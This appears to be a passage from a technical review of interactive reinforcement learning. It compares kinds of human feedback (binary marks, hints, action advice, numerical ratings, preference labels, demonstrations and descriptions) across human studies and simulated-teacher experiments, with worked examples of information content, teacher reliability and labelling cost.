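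The advantage over good-or-bad marks is larger than the number of possible answers would suggest. An answer with three options conveys at most 1.6 bits, compared with 1 bit for an answer with two. But in billiards, the simulated teacher called a shot "good" only if it was within 5° of the right direction. If the agent shoots at random and only one direction is right, this happens about 3% of the time, so each mark conveys only about 0.18 bits on average. A hint conveys about 1 bit, roughly five times as much, because "clockwise" and "anticlockwise" are about equally likely. In navigation the tolerance was 20°, which gives about 0.5 bits per mark and predicts only a twofold advantage, so information content alone does not explain the tenfold difference.

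The researchers also gave 500 hints themselves in less than 40 minutes, under five seconds each. These hints were enough to train a navigation policy in simulation, which then guided a physical robot through several obstacle courses with few collisions. The researchers did not collect good-or-bad marks or demonstrations from people for comparison.

Hints can also adjust a policy after training. When the researchers rotated the robot's distance sensor by 15°, its success rate fell from 93% to 72%, and 500 hints raised it to 82%. But the method failed when the robot moved to a building with narrow corridors and doorways. The success rate was 68% without hints and 65% when the model could change each heading by up to 60°. Allowing changes of up to 180° reduced it to 61%, although the path-planning program reached 93% with the same limit. The model had learned to make small corrections, but the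 new building required very different routes.

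## How accurately and how willingly people give each kind

Most of the teachers in the previous section were programs that answered on time, almost always correctly, and for as long as the experiment lasted. People react late, change their standards, get tired and stop. If these weaknesses affect some formats more than others, a comparison using simulated teachers may favour the wrong format. Several research groups have therefore studied human teachers.

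### Judging the last action or naming the next one

*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) compared binary signals with action advice in Mountain Car, the valley task that Knox and Stone used to test TAMER. The teachers were 20 students with no machine learning experience. Ten could mark the car's last action as correct or incorrect, and the other ten could tell it to accelerate left or right next. At each step, they had about half a second to press one of two keys or do nothing.

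Everyone was first told that the way to solve the task is to drive as high as possible on one side, then turn and accelerate the other way. The best action is therefore to accelerate in the direction the car is already moving, and the researchers could check every key press against this rule. Each student taught for one session and stopped when they thought the agent had learned or were tired of helping.

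| Measure | Students who recommended actions, compared with those who judged them | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of key presses | Almost twice as high | Below 0.001 |
| Number of steps with a key press | More than twice as many | 0.037 |
| Share of steps with a key press | Almost twice as high | 0.110 |

The p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if the two formats were equivalent. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, but Bignold and colleagues set the threshold at 0.1146, which is exactly the p-value of another of their results, that recommenders felt the agent followed them better. By the usual standard, the first two differences in the table are significant and the third is not.

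Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so if the recommenders were almost twice as accurate as the judges, the judges can't have been right much more than half the time, which is about what they would have scored by pressing the two keys at random.

The difference in willingness is harder to interpret. The car always carried out a recommended action, so recommenders saw an immediate effect. Their cars also reached higher speeds, and students helped more often in states that a car reaches only once it drives well. Recommenders may have kept giving advice partly because they were succeeding. Most students in both groups said they were happy with how much time they spent.

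Bignold and colleagues did not set out to measure which agents learned better. For that, they refer to Griffith and colleagues' work on policy shaping, which they describe as a test of recommended actions. But its Advise algorithm uses good-or-bad marks, so the work doesn't show which agents learn better.

### How far late reactions explain the gap

Bignold and colleagues suggest that late reactions caused much of the difference in accuracy. While the car rolls to the right, "accelerate right" remains the best action for many steps, so a recommendation that arrives one step late is usually still correct. But a late "bad" applies to a different action from the one the student judged.

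A simple calculation shows how damaging this could be. The car has three actions, because it can also coast. If an untrained agent picks among them at random, one action in three is the best one. Now imagine a student who judges perfectly but always one step late. She presses "good" a third of the time, and the action that receives her mark is the best one a third of the time. Her mark is therefore correct with probability

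1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 2/3 = 5/9 ≈ 56%

Even these matches are coincidences, because successive random actions are unrelated and her marks contain no information about the actions they are assigned to. Late reactions alone could lower a perfect judge's accuracy to roughly the level seen in the experiment.

The mistakes fit this explanation. Recommenders made most of their mistakes in the states where the best action switches from one direction to the other, which is where a late recommendation does harm. The judges' mistakes had no obvious pattern. But the researchers did not test the explanation directly, for example by slowing the agent down or by spreading each mark over several recent steps, as TAMER does.

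Judging may also be inherently harder than recommending. A recommender can follow one rule and anticipate the next state, but a judge also has to notice which action the agent chose. Judges may also have made more errors because they tended to praise. On average, 66% of their marks were positive, and at least one student gave only praise. Bignold and colleagues treat any share above 50% as a bias, but 66% would be accurate for an agent that acted well two-thirds of the time.

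If lateness is the main cause, much of the gap should disappear when the agent waits for each answer or asks about a recorded action. The remaining experiments in this section that used recordings avoided the problem.

### Four ways to teach a lunar lander

In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) compared how much effort different formats require. They recruited 150 online workers and kept the 144 who completed the study properly. Half of them taught a simulated spacecraft to land upright between two flags. Each person used four formats, in varying order, and answered five questions with each.

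| Name in the study | Equivalent format | What people did | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing | Demonstration | Flew the lander with the keyboard | 1 |
| Sorting | Preference label | Chose the better of two videos | 2 |
| Categorizing | Binary signal | Gave one video a thumbs up or down | 3 |
| Evaluating | A mark on a segment that the teacher selects | Marked the best part of one video with a slider | 4 |

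Marking the best part of a video took the longest, and people rated it the most demanding, most frustrating and hardest to use. Preference labels took longer than demonstrations or thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and people were less confident in their answers. They also rated preference labels more mentally demanding than thumbs ratings.

The researchers also tried to measure mental load objectively. People pressed a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink, and a slow reaction suggested that the main task was taking up their attention. In the lander task, the only significant difference was that people reacted more slowly while flying the lander than while giving a thumbs up or down. This doesn't match their own ratings, in which marking the best part was clearly the hardest. Koppol and colleagues suggest the mismatch arose because people spent longer on the difficult questions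 and so had more opportunities to respond to the circle.

The other 72 people used the same four formats for image captions. They wrote a caption, approved or rejected one, chose between two, or marked the parts of the image that best supported one. They again found marking the hardest, but the order of preference changed, so the easiest format depends partly on the task. Approving or rejecting a caption now came first, choosing between two second and writing one third.

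In the lander task, comparing two videos took longer and felt more demanding than judging one. By contrast, *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) describes comparisons as widely used because people often find them easier to give than absolute scores.

The most taxing format that Koppol and colleagues tested, which they describe as identifying good behaviour, required people to find where the best behaviour began and ended. Its difficulty doesn't show that absolute judgements are hard in general, because a thumbs up or down is also an absolute judgement and was among the easiest formats.

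The study does not fully refute the argument for preferences, which mainly concerns detailed scores and the difficulty of keeping a steady standard over hundreds of judgements. Each person in the study gave only five thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and successful and failed landings are easy to tell apart. The study also measured how confident people were, not how accurate they were.

Marking the best segment of a video is the most tiring format, but it may still be worth using. A 50-step video contains 1,275 possible segments, so marking the best one conveys up to 10.3 bits, compared with 1 bit for a thumbs up or down. Marking a segment also makes credit assignment easier, because the teacher points to the steps that mattered.

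### Two buttons or a scale from 0 to 10

In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) tested whether people keep a steady standard by having 90 online workers judge the same behaviour twice. Each worker judged 200 three-second clips, each showing a single movement by a robot arm trying to press a green button. Half of the workers pressed "good" or "bad", and the other half chose a number from 0 to 10. The second hundred clips were identical to the first, but nobody told the workers this.

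The table compares the workers' agreement with their own earlier answers to the agreement expected from someone who picks every answer at random.

| Format | Agreement with own earlier answer | Agreement from random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10, exact match | 25.2% | 9.1% |
| 0 to 10, within 1 point | 58.2% | 25.6% |
| 0 to 10, within 2 points | 77.7% | 40.5% |

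People rarely gave the same number twice on the 11-point scale, but they were about as consistent with it as with two buttons if answers within two points of each other count as agreement. That allowance is generous, but it does not obviously favour the scale, because random answers would still agree less often under this rule than with two buttons. The comparison with random answers is only a rough guide, since real people choose some answers more often than others.

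The two-button group was also far from perfectly consistent. If each worker had a fixed opinion of every clip and made independent slips, they would have to give their intended answer about 86% of the time to reach the observed agreement (0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76). Each press would then convey at most 0.42 bits about the worker's opinion, which may itself be wrong.

Some of the inconsistency came from workers changing how they answered, rather than from slips. For 74 of the 90 workers, the average answer shifted by more than 5% of the scale between the two halves, usually upwards. The pattern of answers changed significantly for 27 of the 45 workers who used the scale and 15 of the 45 who used two buttons. On average, a worker's pattern also differed significantly from those of 84% of the others in the scale group and 58% in the two-button group. An agent that combines ratings from several people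 therefore cannot assume that one person's 7 means the same as another's.

The scale took hardly any extra time. The whole session lasted 29 minutes and 22 seconds on average with two buttons and 29 minutes and 56 seconds with the scale. Yu and colleagues also found no significant difference between the two formats in how closely people's answers matched the quantities that TAMER, COACH and policy shaping try to estimate.

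### Making noisy ratings usable

Numerical ratings must be divided into good and bad before a learning algorithm designed for good-or-bad marks can use them. The right cut-off depends on the teacher. A generous teacher might give 8 or 9 to good moves and 5 or 6 to bad ones, so a cut-off at the middle of the scale would count some bad moves as good. Yu and colleagues developed STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics) to infer the cut-off from each person's ratings.

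STEADY sorts the ratings into a good group and a bad group. It splits the first 20 at their average, then tries each new rating in both groups and keeps the placement that puts the groups further apart. It measures this separation with the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which ratings would have to move to turn one group's distribution into the other's.

For example, suppose a teacher's good group is 8, 9 and 9, her bad group is 5 and 6, and her next rating is another 6. The distance between the groups would be 2.5 if the new rating joined the good group and 3.0 if it joined the bad group. STEADY chooses the larger distance and labels the rating as bad, whereas a cut-off at 5 would have labelled it as good.

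STEADY also gives each label a weight. A rating counts for more if it lies beyond its own group's average, away from the other group, and for less if it lies between the two groups. If a new rating could plausibly belong to either group, STEADY swaps extreme members of the groups to reduce their overlap. The agent therefore learns from a good-or-bad label but keeps some of the information about how good or bad the teacher thought the action was.

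The researchers trained a separate TAMER agent on each person's answers and tested it ten times on the physical robot. Scores could range from −50 to 14. Agents trained with STEADY scored an average of 4.22 points more than agents trained on good-or-bad marks, and 5.12 more than agents trained on the raw ratings minus 5. The STEADY agents also scored higher than agents trained with a fixed cut-off or with a cut-off that followed the teacher's recent average.

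The raw ratings were therefore slightly less useful than good-or-bad marks, and the benefit came from interpreting each teacher's ratings individually. But the comparison was somewhat uneven, because the good-or-bad marks received no similar processing. The task was also simple, and each clip showed only one action, so there was little doubt about what a rating referred to.

### Turning live ratings into comparisons

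Changing standards are a bigger problem when people watch an agent learn. A teacher may praise the agent for exploring at first and later expect it to head for the goal, as the virtual-dog experiment with COACH also suggested. A reward model trained to predict the ratings directly then has different targets for the same behaviour.

*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) avoids this by comparing only ratings that a person gave within a few seconds of each other. It uses recordings from an earlier system, GUIDE, in which 50 people continuously rated agents on a scale from −1 to 1. Each person spent five minutes teaching bowling, ten minutes teaching an agent to find treasure in a maze-like world, and ten minutes teaching hide-and-seek. A reward model trained on the ratings then replaced the person while the agent continued to practise.

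The conversion works as follows:

1. Take ten consecutive ratings, which cover five seconds.
2. Form every possible pair, which gives 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs.
3. Label the behaviour with the higher rating as preferred, or call a tie if the ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, which is 0.1 points.
4. Train a reward model on these labels with the Bradley–Terry formula.

A person might rate exploring 0.6 and standing still 0.2 early on, then rate the same behaviours 0.1 and −0.3 ten minutes later. A model that predicts ratings has to fit both 0.6 and 0.1 for exploring. Exploring is rated above standing still both times, so a comparison between the two gives the same result.

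Comparing nearby ratings helped when the ratings were good. For the 15 people with the highest scores on a set of cognitive tests, agents trained on the comparisons did better than GUIDE in all three tasks. When the researchers included all 50 people, the agents did slightly worse than GUIDE at finding treasure. The comparisons remove the effect of slow changes in a person's standard, but they cannot correct ratings from someone who was inattentive or misunderstood the task. Performance fell when the researchers compared ratings from any time in the session, and when they removed the rule for ties.

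A second version combines different people's judgements by training a reward model for each person, having all 50 models vote on each pair, and using the average vote as the label. If 40 models vote for the first behaviour and 10 for the second, the label records a strong but not certain preference. This version did best whether the researchers looked at the top 15 people or all 50. In the treasure and hide-and-seek tasks, it outperformed rewards designed by experts.

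The voting version also used far more human input. Fifty people teaching for ten minutes each give more than eight hours of feedback, while an agent that learns from one person gets ten minutes. The result shows that a group's ratings can be useful even when individuals make mistakes, but it doesn't show that voting makes better use of each minute of human time.

### How demanding is rating?

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, let people choose their own rating scale. Eight people rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a one-legged robot hopping, or both. They could replay clips, skip the ones they were unsure about, and add a new rating if a clip was worse than any they had seen. Some used only 4 different ratings and others as many as 12.

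The learning method uses the order of the ratings and ignores the distances between them. It takes one clip from each rating level, ranks the clips by their predicted returns, and compares these ranks with the person's ratings:

loss = (1/n) Σ (predicted rank − rating)²

If a person rates three clips 1, 2 and 0, and the reward model predicts ranks of 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.67. Training adjusts the model until its ranking matches the person's. The person therefore only has to give a 7 to clips they consider better than the ones they give a 6, and doesn't have to keep the steps between ratings equal.

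With 100 ratings per person, this method beat an earlier one that assigns each rating level a fixed range of returns. Its average return was −27.7, compared with −44.6 for the earlier method, on the reaching task and 1,410, compared with 724, on the hopping task. The new method did almost as well with human ratings as with simulated ones, although people often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns.

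People also reported little strain. On a standard workload survey with a scale from 1 to 7, they averaged 2.05 overall, 2.29 for both mental demand and effort, and 1.71 for feeling hurried. The study took about an hour.

These scores are weak evidence about rating in general. The researchers added the survey partway through, so the first three people didn't fill it in, and seven of the eight participants had a background in computing. Kharyal and colleagues cite earlier work by White and others in which people found ratings less demanding than preferences, but their study cannot confirm this because nobody in it gave preference labels.

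People may also supply different information when they can choose the format. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), 30 people worked with language-model agents on 20 writing or data-visualisation tasks each. They could send messages, edit the result, change the agent's plan or revise the criteria for success, and they used all four options.

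In a test on recorded sessions, learning from messages alone raised the agents' average success from 80.8% to 81.9% in writing and from 66.4% to 68.0% in visualisation. Learning from everything people did raised it to 84.9% and 75.6%, so edits and other direct changes contained useful information that the messages lacked. But Wang and colleagues did not measure the time or mental effort each kind of input took, so the gains do not show which was most efficient.

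### What one label costs

A thumbs up, a preference label and a recommended action each count as one advice unit. Time is the easiest difference between them to correct for. Yu and colleagues' workers needed about nine seconds per clip, including the instructions, whether they had two possible answers or eleven. Comparing pairs of clips shown one after the other would have added at least three seconds per answer. A thousand good-or-bad marks would then take about as long as 750 preference labels. Kharyal and colleagues acknowledge the same imbalance in their simulated experiments, where a teacher giving preferences had to assess twice as many clips to produce the same number of labels.

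The accuracy of feedback can matter much more than the time it takes to give. In Mountain Car, a mark and a recommendation each took one key press and had two possible values, but the recommendations were almost twice as accurate. Suppose an agent follows the majority of several independent marks on the same action. To be right about 95% of the time, it needs three marks if each is 86% accurate and about 65 if each is 60% accurate.

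People may also give more labels in one format than in another. The students who judged actions in Mountain Car made fewer than half as many key presses as those who recommended actions. An experiment in which a simulated teacher gives 1,000 labels of each kind doesn't account for this difference.

Even the number of labels can be an ambiguous measure of a teacher's effort. Ji and Chen turn ten ratings into 45 preference labels without asking the teacher for anything more, so counting labels instead of ratings would make the same five seconds of teaching look like 4.5 times as much work.

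Correcting for these differences would not always favour the same format. Researchers underestimate the effort that preference labels take when they ignore viewing time, and the effort that live good-or-bad marks take when they ignore late reactions. A scale can provide more information than two buttons in almost the same time, but only if the learning method accounts for each person's standards. None of these experiments measured accuracy, time and the agent's learning across all the main formats, so there is no general rate for converting one kind of label into another.

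## Six kinds of feedback from one simulated teacher

With a simulated teacher, researchers can compare many kinds of feedback at once, but they need a common way to interpret a rating, a demonstration and a "bad" signal.

### Every answer as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice. To interpret an answer, the agent has to know which options the teacher could have chosen. It also needs a "grounding", a rule that translates each option into behaviour, because a reward function can score behaviour but not a sentence or a button press. The probability that the teacher chooses option c is then

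P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

Here r(c) is the total reward for the behaviour that option c stands for, and the sum runs over all options c′. If an option stands for several behaviours, r(c) is their average reward. As in B-Pref, β sets how reliably the teacher picks the best option. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model with β added. If the two rewards are 3 and 1, the teacher picks the better option 50% of the time when β = 0, 55% when β = 0.1, 88% when β = 1 and 99.8% when β = 3.

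| Feedback | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Preference label | The two attempts shown | The attempt itself |
| Demonstration | Every attempt the teacher could have performed | The attempt itself |
| Good-or-bad mark | "Good" or "bad" | "Good": what the agent did. "Bad": what the teacher expected it to do |
| Pushing a robot | Every push the teacher could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
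| Switching the agent off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping on the spot, or carrying on as planned |
| Instruction in words | Every sentence the teacher could have used | The average of all attempts that fit the sentence |

A good-or-bad mark therefore indicates whether the agent did better or worse than the teacher expected, much as in COACH. The teacher also gives information by doing nothing, because leaving the agent running is a choice not to switch it off.

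A preference question specifies both options, but with a demonstration the agent has to assume what else the teacher could have done. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can lead to a wrong reward function. For example, if the teacher takes the long way round because she doesn't know about a shortcut, the agent may infer that she dislikes the shortcut.

### What one answer rules out

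Suppose the agent in the key-and-door room starts with a list of four possible goals, one of which is its teacher's. Achieving the teacher's goal at any point in an attempt earns 10 points, and each step subtracts 0.1. To keep the arithmetic short, assume only four attempts are possible. The key lies beside the south wall, so an agent that fetches the key also reaches the wall.

| Possible goal | Fetch the key and stop (8 steps) | Walk to the door and stop (8 steps) | Fetch the key and open the door (20 steps) | Walk to the south wall and stop (5 steps) |
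|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door | −0.8 | −0.8 | 8.0 | −0.5 |
| Pick up the key | 9.2 | −0.8 | 8.0 | −0.5 |
| Reach the door | −0.8 | 9.2 | 8.0 | −0.5 |
| Reach the south wall | 9.2 | −0.8 | 8.0 | 9.5 |

If a teacher who never makes mistakes demonstrates the 20-step attempt, she rules out every goal for which another attempt scores higher. If she had only wanted the agent to pick up the key, she would have stopped after 8 steps and earned 9.2 points instead of 8. The same reasoning rules out reaching the door and reaching the south wall, which leaves only opening the door.

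If she instead prefers fetching the key to walking to the door, she rules out only "reach the door". If all four goals started out equally likely and β = 1, her answer lowers the probability of the correct goal from 25% to 20%. This happens because, under the formula, a teacher who wants the door open would choose at random between these two attempts, since both fail and score −0.8, whereas teachers who want the agent to reach the key or the wall would almost always prefer fetching the key. A real teacher who wants the door open would probably prefer fetching the key too, and the regret model of Knox and colleagues can account for this preference.

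Other comparisons are more useful. If the teacher prefers the 20-step attempt to fetching the key and stopping, she rules out both "pick up the key" and "reach the south wall". If she also prefers it to walking to the door, only the correct goal remains. A demonstration is equivalent to comparing one attempt with every alternative, but here two well-chosen comparisons give the same information.

These results all depend on the teacher's reliability, β. After the same demonstration, the probability of the correct goal is 63% if β = 1 but only 32% if β = 0.1.

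Jeon and colleagues give a similar example in which an agent crosses a room with a rug. A teacher who prefers a path around the rug to one across it rules out reward functions that favour walking on the rug. Both paths end at the same place, so her choice gives no information about the destination. A demonstration does give that information, because the teacher could instead have shown a path that never reaches the destination.

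### Ten thousand items of each kind

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of feedback from a simulated teacher. They first trained expert agents on the true reward, then collected segments of up to 50 steps from different stages of that training, so that the segments included both clumsy and skilled behaviour. The simulated teacher had access to the true reward and to the actions the experts would choose.

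| Feedback | How the program produces it | What the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Sorts segments by total reward into ten equally wide bands, numbered 1 to 10 | To predict the number |
| Comparison | Prefers the segment with the higher total and skips pairs that are nearly equal | To score the preferred segment higher |
| Demonstration | Has the experts act from a recorded state and keeps the best result | To score it above a segment of random behaviour |
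| Correction | Has the experts act from the start of a segment and keeps the result if it is better | To score it above the original segment |
| Description | Groups similar states and actions and gives each group its average reward | To predict that reward |
| Descriptive preference | Chooses the better of two such groups | To score the better group higher |

In the key-and-door room, a description might be "toggling a locked door without the key is worth nothing", and a descriptive preference might be "picking up a key is better than toggling a locked door". Each applies to many similar moments rather than to one recorded attempt.

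For ratings and descriptions, training minimises the squared error. If the model's predicted rewards for a segment add up to 5 and the segment is rated 7, the squared error is (7 − 5)² = 4. The other four types of feedback use the Bradley–Terry model and the same cross-entropy loss as Christiano and colleagues.

Demonstrations and corrections use the same expert behaviour and differ only in what the reward model compares it with. For example, a demonstration of fetching the key might be paired with spinning on the spot, while a correction would be paired with the agent's failed walk to the door. The correction more directly targets the mistake the agent needs to unlearn, but its two segments may differ only slightly.

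The researchers generated 10,000 items of each type of feedback for each of ten environments: six simulated robots that walk, run or swim, one robot-arm task and three driving tasks. They repeated this with five separate datasets to allow for chance. They trained each reward model once and then kept it fixed while a new agent practised. The agent therefore could not get new labels when it reached unfamiliar states, unlike in the 2017 experiments.

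### Comparisons were not the best

When the feedback had no errors, some types produced agents as good as the experts in three environments. In others, such as Swimmer and Ant, agents did much worse than agents trained on the true reward. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally gave the best results, although demonstrations did best on Swimmer. Across the environments, at least one other type matched or beat comparisons.

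Descriptions probably did so well partly because each one directly gives the average reward for one kind of step, so they require almost no credit assignment. The 10,000 groups also covered all of the recorded behaviour, about half a million steps, or roughly 50 per group.

To simulate mistakes, the researchers added random noise to the rewards behind each answer. At the lowest level, the noise in a rating had a standard deviation of about 1 point. For comparisons, the program chose the segment with the higher total after adding noise, so it mostly made mistakes when the two totals were close. For demonstrations, the researchers instead changed the recorded states and actions.

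As noise increased, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more of their agreement with the true reward than those trained on descriptions. But agents often still performed well, and moderate noise sometimes helped, especially with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest the noise stopped the reward model from learning too much from pairs that were almost equally good.

These tests may underestimate the damage people's mistakes would cause. The researchers point out that a person can press the wrong button even when the choice is obvious, whereas the noise they added rarely reversed obvious answers. In the earlier B-Pref experiments, randomly reversing one comparison in ten often harmed learning. People's accuracy also varies with the type of feedback, as the Mountain Car experiment showed, but the researchers added the same amount of noise to every type.

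### Why an accurate reward model can produce a poor agent

Metz and colleagues also measured how closely each learned reward function agreed with the true one on recordings not used for training. Agreement was high for most types of feedback but lower for demonstrations and corrections, partly because the program generated those two types from the experts' behaviour and not directly from the true reward.

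However, agreement was a poor predictor of the agent's performance. On Humanoid, a simulated human body, agents came close to expert performance with reward functions that agreed relatively little with the true reward, particularly those learned from demonstrations. On Ant, agreement was high but the agents performed poorly.

A reward function can be inaccurate but useful, as in the key-and-door room. The true reward there is zero until the door opens. A learned reward that rises as the agent approaches the key, and again as it carries the key to the door, differs from the true reward at almost every step but makes the task much easier to learn.

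The opposite can happen when an agent's behaviour differs from the recordings. A reward model may be right about every recorded state but still give a high score to a strange posture that appears in none of them. An agent that practises for long enough may find that posture and keep using it. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that their reward models are reliable only for behaviour similar to the recordings. To judge a type of feedback, researchers therefore have to train an agent with it as well as check the reward model's accuracy.

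### What equal numbers hide

Ten thousand comparisons, at about four seconds each, would take a person 11 hours. Ten thousand demonstrations of 50 steps contain 500,000 actions, so if each action counts as one advice unit, the demonstrations require 50 times as many advice units as the comparisons. For some of these robots, such as Humanoid, nobody could give the demonstrations by hand. To correct the agent, the teacher must both watch its segment and perform a better one.

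Descriptions would be even harder to collect. The program described each group by averaging its states and actions, which for a walking robot gives a long list of joint angles, speeds and forces. A person can't tell from such a list what reward the group should get. Metz and colleagues agree that collecting descriptions from people is difficult, but note that earlier work has asked people to judge groups of similar states. Descriptions may be more practical in a grid world, where a person can describe a situation in words, such as "at a locked door without a key".

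The number of items also affects the ranking. With fewer items, all types of feedback became less effective, but comparisons lost less than ratings and descriptions did. The test was somewhat unfair to ratings and descriptions because the program had still defined the rating bands and the groups using the full dataset. Even so, the success of descriptions with 10,000 items doesn't show that they would be the best choice with a few hundred.

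All of the main tests also used the true reward to generate most of the feedback, which works poorly when rewards are rare, as in the key-and-door room. The researchers tried using regret instead, based on an expert agent's estimates of future reward. They report that this can give a stronger signal in tasks with rare rewards. On the simulated robots, which earn reward at almost every step, it gave nearly the same feedback as the true reward.

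### Combining the six types

A system could use several types of feedback at once, in the hope that each makes up for the weaknesses of the others. Metz and colleagues tried this by training one reward model per type, converting their predictions to a common scale and averaging them. In a second version, predictions counted for more when the model was more certain:

combined reward = Σ (prediction / uncertainty) / Σ (1 / uncertainty)

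Each reward model consisted of four overlapping networks, and its uncertainty was how much they disagreed. Suppose one reward model predicts a reward of 2 with an uncertainty of 0.5, and another predicts −1 with an uncertainty of 1. A plain average gives 0.5, while the weighted formula gives (4 − 1) / (2 + 1) = 1.

On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the combination matched the best single type and clearly beat the average of the six types. On Walker2d, it was no better than the average and sometimes worse. This weighting can't detect a model that is wrong but has low estimated uncertainty, and the researchers suspect that their uncertainty measure was poorly calibrated.

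A preliminary experiment on HalfCheetah suggests that choosing the right types of feedback matters more than using all of them. Corrections had given the worst results on this task. Every pair of types that excluded corrections did better than either type alone, and combinations of three also improved considerably without them. But the researchers could identify corrections as the weak type only because they had tested the agents on the true reward, which a real teaching system does not have.

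### When comparisons tell more than demonstrations

The choice of format also depends on the teacher's reliability. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested this in a 10×10 grid of coloured squares, where the agent had to learn the reward for each of four colours. A simulated teacher gave demonstrations, compared trajectories or chose when the agent should stop. For each format, the researchers calculated how much information the best question would provide on average.

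When β was the same for every format, demonstrations provided the most information if the teacher was reliable, but comparisons provided more if she was unreliable, even though a demonstration is a choice from many more options.

The four attempts in the key-and-door room show the same pattern. When β is 0.1 or 1, the best comparison to ask about is between fetching the key and walking to the door.

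| Teacher's reliability | One demonstration | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 0.09 bits | 0.11 bits |
| β = 1 | 1.14 bits | 0.70 bits |
| No mistakes | 2 bits | 1 bit |

The 20-step attempt earns 8 points whichever goal the teacher has, so an unreliable teacher often demonstrates it, and the agent learns little about her goal. A comparison can leave out this safe option and make her choose between two attempts that suit different goals.

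Ghosal and colleagues explain their result the same way. In an artificial example with many safe options, they found that demonstrations overtook comparisons at a β of about 1. That value depends on the units of the reward, so it is not a general threshold. If every reward were ten times larger, a teacher who behaved the same way would have one-tenth the β, and the crossover would move to about 0.1.

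The researchers conclude that a common strategy, starting with demonstrations and refining the result with comparisons, is not always best. If the teacher is bad at demonstrating, it may be better to start with comparisons.

### Estimating how reliable the teacher is

A system needs to know β to choose a format this way. Ghosal and colleagues estimated it by telling the teacher how much each colour was worth and checking how well her feedback matched those values. In simulations, 20 answers per format were enough to estimate β with an average error of about 0.05.

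Overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the teacher mistakenly chooses an option worth 2 points less than the best one. Under the correct reward function, the probability of this choice is at most e^(−2β). If the system assumes β = 1, this limit is about 14%, so the correct reward function remains plausible. If it assumes β = 5, the limit is below 0.005%, and the system will probably settle on a different reward function that makes the mistake look like a good choice. If the teacher never makes mistakes, the correct reward function fits her answers as well as any other, whatever value of β the system assumes.

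A cautious low estimate of the teacher's reliability can still cause problems when the system chooses which feedback format to request. In one simulation, the teacher was very reliable at comparisons (β = 10) but poor at demonstrations (β = 0.1). A system that assumed β = 1 for both underestimated how useful comparisons would be, and knowing the true values helped most with choosing the questions. In another simulation, where the system overestimated the teacher's reliability in every format, knowing the true values helped most with interpreting the answers.

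The formula assumes random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones. Estimating β still helped when a simulated teacher cared too much about immediate rewards or paid attention only to the most extreme moments. It did not help when the teacher was too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen next, because no value of β describes that behaviour well.

Ghosal and colleagues also tested the method with seven people, who each gave 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons. The researchers deliberately made demonstrating difficult by having the agent move six times a second and keep sliding in the same direction if the person didn't press a key. People had unlimited time for the comparisons and saw how many steps each trajectory spent on each colour. Estimating β significantly improved what the system learned from demonstrations, and helped most when the system could choose between the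 two formats. It made no significant difference for comparisons alone, which people answered almost perfectly.

This supports measuring reliability separately for each format, but the researchers created the difference in difficulty themselves. They also acknowledge that their system ignores the time and mental effort each answer takes. It would therefore choose a demonstration over a slightly less informative comparison, even if the demonstration took ten times as long.

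### Comparing actions or whole attempts

Teachers can also compare two possible actions in the same state, such as turning left or moving forward. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how many labels are enough to guarantee a good policy with either kind of comparison. For whole attempts, they assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and for single actions, that the same is true of the advantage. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the sizes of the features and weights, the totals grow as follows:

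whole attempts: κ² H⁵ d² / ε²

single actions: κ² H³ d² / ε²

Here H is the number of steps in an attempt, and ε is how far the policy's expected reward may fall short of the best possible. The factor κ reflects how difficult it is to work out rewards from choices:

κ = 2 + eˣ + e⁻ˣ

For whole attempts, x is the largest possible total reward, while for single actions it is the most reward the agent can lose through one wrong action if it acts perfectly afterwards. If an attempt can earn at most 10 points, κ is about 22,000, compared with about 9.5 if one wrong action can lose at most 2 points. Because the formulas contain κ², this difference alone reduces the number of labels guaranteed to be enough by a factor of more than five million.

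The factor grows so quickly because obvious choices reveal little about the size of a difference. The teacher almost always prefers the better of two attempts, whether it is better by 10 points or by 12. An agent would need an enormous number of answers to tell those two cases apart.

Comparing single actions therefore has the greatest advantage when an attempt can earn a lot of reward but the agent can easily recover from a single mistake. A wrong turn in an open room, for example, may add only a few steps. In Sokoban, one push can make the puzzle unsolvable and lose all the reward the attempt could have earned, so κ is the same for both formats. The choice of format also matters little in BabyAI, where the total reward is at most 1. κ lies between 4 and 5.1 there, so κ² can differ by a factor of only about 1.6.

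These formulas give a number of labels that is enough but may be more than necessary, so the true difference may be much smaller. They also assume that the teacher judges each action by what would happen if the agent acted perfectly afterwards. As with regret, this takes expertise.

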